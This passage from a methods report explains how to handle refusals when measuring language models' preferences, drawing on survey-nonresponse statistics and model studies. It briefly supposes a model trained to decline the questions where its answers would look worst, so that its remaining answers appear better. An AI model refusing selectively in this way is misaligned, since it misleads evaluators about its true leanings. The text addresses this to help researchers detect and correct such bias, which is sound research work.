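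Stronger assumptions narrow the range but are harder to defend, a trade-off that Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". One intermediate assumption comes from the American survey on eight policies, where the views of people who declined seemed to fall between an even split and the views of those who answered. If the same held for the model, its share for A would be between 58 and 70 per cent. Nobody has shown that this holds for models, so a researcher who uses this range should say where it comes from.

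Replies of "equal" should be counted separately from refusals, because they answer the question. If 40 of the 120 replies had said that the tasks were equally good, those 40 could not have been hidden preferences for A, and the upper end would fall from 88 to 68 per cent. *Mind the Gap* dropped both "equal" and "depends" to avoid ties. These replies made up between 48.2 and 100 per cent of a model's answers to the abstract comparisons, so a model at 100 per cent had no answers left to rank.

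### When silence hides an opinion

Dropping people who decline is most misleading when one side declines more than the other, a problem statisticians call selection bias. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, found signs of it in American answers about race. A 1992 survey asked whether the government in Washington should make sure that white and black children go to the same schools. A filter question came first, and 35.3 per cent of respondents declined. Of those who answered, 49.4 per cent were in favour. Berinsky suspected that some opponents had declined because they feared sounding racist.

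He tested this with a model made of two equations:

1. The first predicts whether a person answers, using characteristics such as political knowledge and how hard it was to reach them for the interview.
2. The second predicts whether the person supports integration, using characteristics such as party and belief in equality.
3. Neither equation predicts perfectly. The correlation between their errors, written ρ (rho), shows whether people who were unexpectedly willing to answer were also unexpectedly supportive.

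If ρ is zero, declining reveals nothing about a person's opinion beyond what their measured characteristics reveal. Berinsky estimated ρ at 0.75, which means that people who declined to answer leaned towards opposition. Correcting for this reduced estimated support from 49.4 to 35.9 per cent.

That is a very large correction. With no assumptions, support could have been anywhere from 32 to 67 per cent, so 35.9 is close to the bottom of the range and implies that only about 11 per cent of the people who declined were in favour. The result also depends on the assumption that factors such as political knowledge affect whether people answer but have no further effect on what they think. If people were hiding their views out of embarrassment, they should have declined more often when the interviewer was black, but Berinsky found no clear sign of this, although the estimate was imprecise.

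He had a better check in the 1989 election for mayor of New York, which David Dinkins, who was black, won against Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. A poll that ended the day before gave Dinkins 56.4 per cent of the support for the two men, with 14 per cent of voters undecided. Dinkins received 51.2 per cent, much closer to the corrected estimate of 51.8. But one election isn't enough to tell whether the method is good or was lucky. For undecided voters alone to explain the gap between the poll and the result, they would have had to split about four to one for Giuliani. Some voters may instead have changed their minds or misled the pollster.

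Training could lead a language model to decline questions, much as embarrassment leads people to. If a developer trains a model to decline on the topics where its answers would look worst, the remaining answers will look better than the full set. To correct for this, a researcher needs a factor that changes how often the model declines without changing what it prefers. Berinsky had to find such factors in existing data, but a researcher studying a model can create one by varying how strongly the prompt encourages declining.

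Suppose the researcher changes the prompt to encourage declining less, and the number of declined pairs falls from 120 to 60. The model now picks A 86 times and B 54 times. If the original 80 answers stay the same, the 60 new ones split 30 to 30, so the model evidently leans less towards A in pairs it had previously declined. The no-assumption range also shrinks, to between 43 and 73 per cent. The researcher can compare answers to the original 80 pairs under both prompts to see whether the new prompt changed the choices, a check that Berinsky could not make.

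A correction for nonresponse that works in one study may not work in another. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, the part of the prompt that made models opt out differed between experiments, and in one experiment no part had a clear effect. There is also no equivalent of an election result to check the corrected estimate against.

### Both forms in separate conversations

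Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues compared different people who had received different forms of a question, because someone who answers both forms may let the first answer influence the second. A model can answer both forms in separate conversations, so researchers can follow each answer from one form to the other, as in this invented table for the 200 pairs:

| With the opt-out option | A when forced | B when forced | Total |
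|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 4 | 56 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Declined | 66 | 54 | 120 |
| All | 122 | 78 | 200 |

The first two rows show whether the option to decline changed choices that the model was willing to make. Eight of 80 changed, but some might have changed anyway, since models don't always give the same answer twice. Researchers need to run each form several times to see how much its answers vary.

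The third row becomes more useful if the researcher repeats the forced question with the two tasks in reverse order. A model that chooses at random will pick the same task again in about 60 of the 120 pairs, and one that always takes the first option will never do so. If the model picks the same task in 110 pairs, it has preferences, and the total is near even only because those preferences are split about equally.

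*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) suggests that researchers can sometimes get the forced-choice result by dropping the opt-outs and rescaling the rest, which would save work. It tested models for social bias with and without an option such as "Prefer not to answer". The option rarely changed the balance among the remaining answers by more than 5 points. How often a model opted out was a poor guide to how biased it was.

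But *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a case where rescaling fails. When asked how important family is, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84 per cent and "not very important" 7 per cent. After the researcher removes "not at all important", which had very little probability, the figures might be 75 and 15. Rescaling would have raised both figures in proportion, but the larger one fell. So researchers have to run the forced form, at least on a sample of the questions.

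An opt-out can also fail because the model doesn't use it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models selection problems with a "none of the above" answer. No model chose it when a solution existed. When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3 per cent. A definite answer from a model that could have declined is therefore weak evidence that the model had grounds for that answer.

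### Asking why the model declined

The researcher can also ask the model why it declined, first as an open question and then, in another conversation, with a list of reasons to choose from. This takes little effort and distinguishes replies that a single "don't know" option would group together. But a model can give a reason that had nothing to do with its reply, as PaLM 2 did in the Moral Machine dilemmas. Training can also lead a model to give a stock explanation, such as that it has no preferences because it is an AI, whatever caused the refusal.

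It is safer to treat the stated reason as a prediction and test it in a new conversation:

| Stated reason | Change to the question | What should happen if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on the details | Supply the missing details | The model chooses |
| The tasks are equally good | Make one of them slightly better | It chooses the better one |
| The question is unclear | Define the terms | It chooses |
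| It doesn't express preferences | Ask which task suits a particular user | It chooses for the user and still declines for itself |

These tests can mislead too. Any change to a prompt may lead a model to answer, so the researcher should also try a change that shouldn't matter if the model's stated reason is true. If adding details is just as effective at getting an answer from a model that called the tasks equal, its explanation is weak evidence of why it declined.

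### How the method of reading answers changes them

All of these calculations use counts of A, B and declined, which depend on how the researcher extracts an answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. The first uses the probability of each answer's letter. The second uses the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Very important", adjusted for its length. The third has the model write ten replies and counts the answers. Results from all three changed when the researchers altered the style of the prompt or the order and labels of the options. The second method was the most stable overall, and larger models were more stable than small ones.

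Small technical choices also affected the results. Some models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and for some of these models, reading one token instead of the other changed the top answer on more than half of the questions.

Shen and colleagues point out that a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly steady but uninformative. They therefore tested whether models' answers predicted how the models rated actions in everyday situations, such as taking in a spouse's elderly parents. Most correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4, but some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one.

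When a written reply contained no valid answer, Shen and colleagues divided it equally among the options. For the 200 pairs, this method gives the 58 per cent in the first table. Like the scoring that Scherrer and colleagues used for moral scenarios, the method makes a model that always refuses look undecided.

Ahnert and colleagues compared their eight methods on 32 million simulated answers from ten open models. They measured how well the answers matched those of real people, and how consistent the answers were when the options were reversed or relabelled. On consistency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.27 when answers were read from first-token probabilities, 0.74 when software allowed only the listed answers, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply. Restricting the output also raised accuracy, on a scale from 0 to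 1, by an estimated 0.23 for the 2017 German election but by only 0.02 for the 2016 American election.

Ahnert and colleagues recommend restricting the model's output, which makes sense for predicting how a particular person voted. That task has a right answer, and they counted every invalid reply as wrong, which favours methods that prevent such replies. In a study of a model's own preferences, a refusal may be the most informative reply. Restricted output is therefore a good method for the forced-choice form, but free text with separate codes for "equal", "depends" and refusal is better for the form that lets the model decline.

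Researchers can't correct for the effect of answer format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. *GYROval* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about whether forced choice makes models' cultural leanings look stronger or weaker. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* found that, on questions with no determinate answer, switching from multiple choice to free text clearly changed the answers in about half of the comparisons, and the effect varied with the task.

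### What disappears with the refused questions

For most comparisons, Wightman and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered, but they also published scores for everything each model had answered. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close a model's answers are to those of European survey respondents:

| Model | Questions answered at least once (of 53) | Score on all of these | Score on the 45 shared questions |
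|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 0.607 | 0.581 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53 | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Mistral Large | 53 | 0.717 | 0.708 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 0.695 | 0.699 |

GPT-5.5's score fell because its agreement with people was unusually high on the excluded questions, at roughly 0.75. The two Claude models' scores barely changed, but Sonnet 4.5 had answered only one question outside the shared 45, so its two scores come from almost the same data. The comparison therefore can't show how dropping refused questions affects the models that refused them.

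If all 53 questions count equally, the no-assumption range for Sonnet 4.5's full score is about 0.60 to 0.74. The extremes are unrealistic, since no answer can match everyone in a divided population. Still, the range is too wide to tell whether Sonnet 4.5 or Mistral Large is closer to European opinion.

The excluded questions were also among the most contested. One asked respondents to place themselves between left and right, and 14.9 per cent left it unanswered. Another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, and 13.2 per cent left it unanswered. A study of values that excludes such questions loses some of those on which a model's leanings would matter most. The main findings of Wightman and colleagues concern differences between groups, such as richer and poorer respondents. These differences held up when the researchers resampled the models' answers and refusals,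 while the models' overall scores varied much more.

Missing answers can force an analyst to drop whole models. Hung used five methods to ask his eight models about 15 outcomes. Only 5.3 per cent of the scores were missing, but his analysis required a score for every combination of model, method and outcome, so he had to remove Claude, Hermes and Llama, which made up 37.5 per cent of the data. Among the remaining five models, 87.6 per cent of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's changed with the method. That figure might be different for the three models he removed.

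An answer that counts as valid may still be a refusal. Claude's scorable answers to the exchange-rate questions were all exactly zero. They passed as valid because they were numbers, but they can't be used to rank anything. Claude may have been refusing to trade one outcome for another, or it may have found the trades worthless. Hung suggests asking for an answer within fixed limits next time. A separate option to decline would also help distinguish a refusal from a judgment that the trade is worthless.
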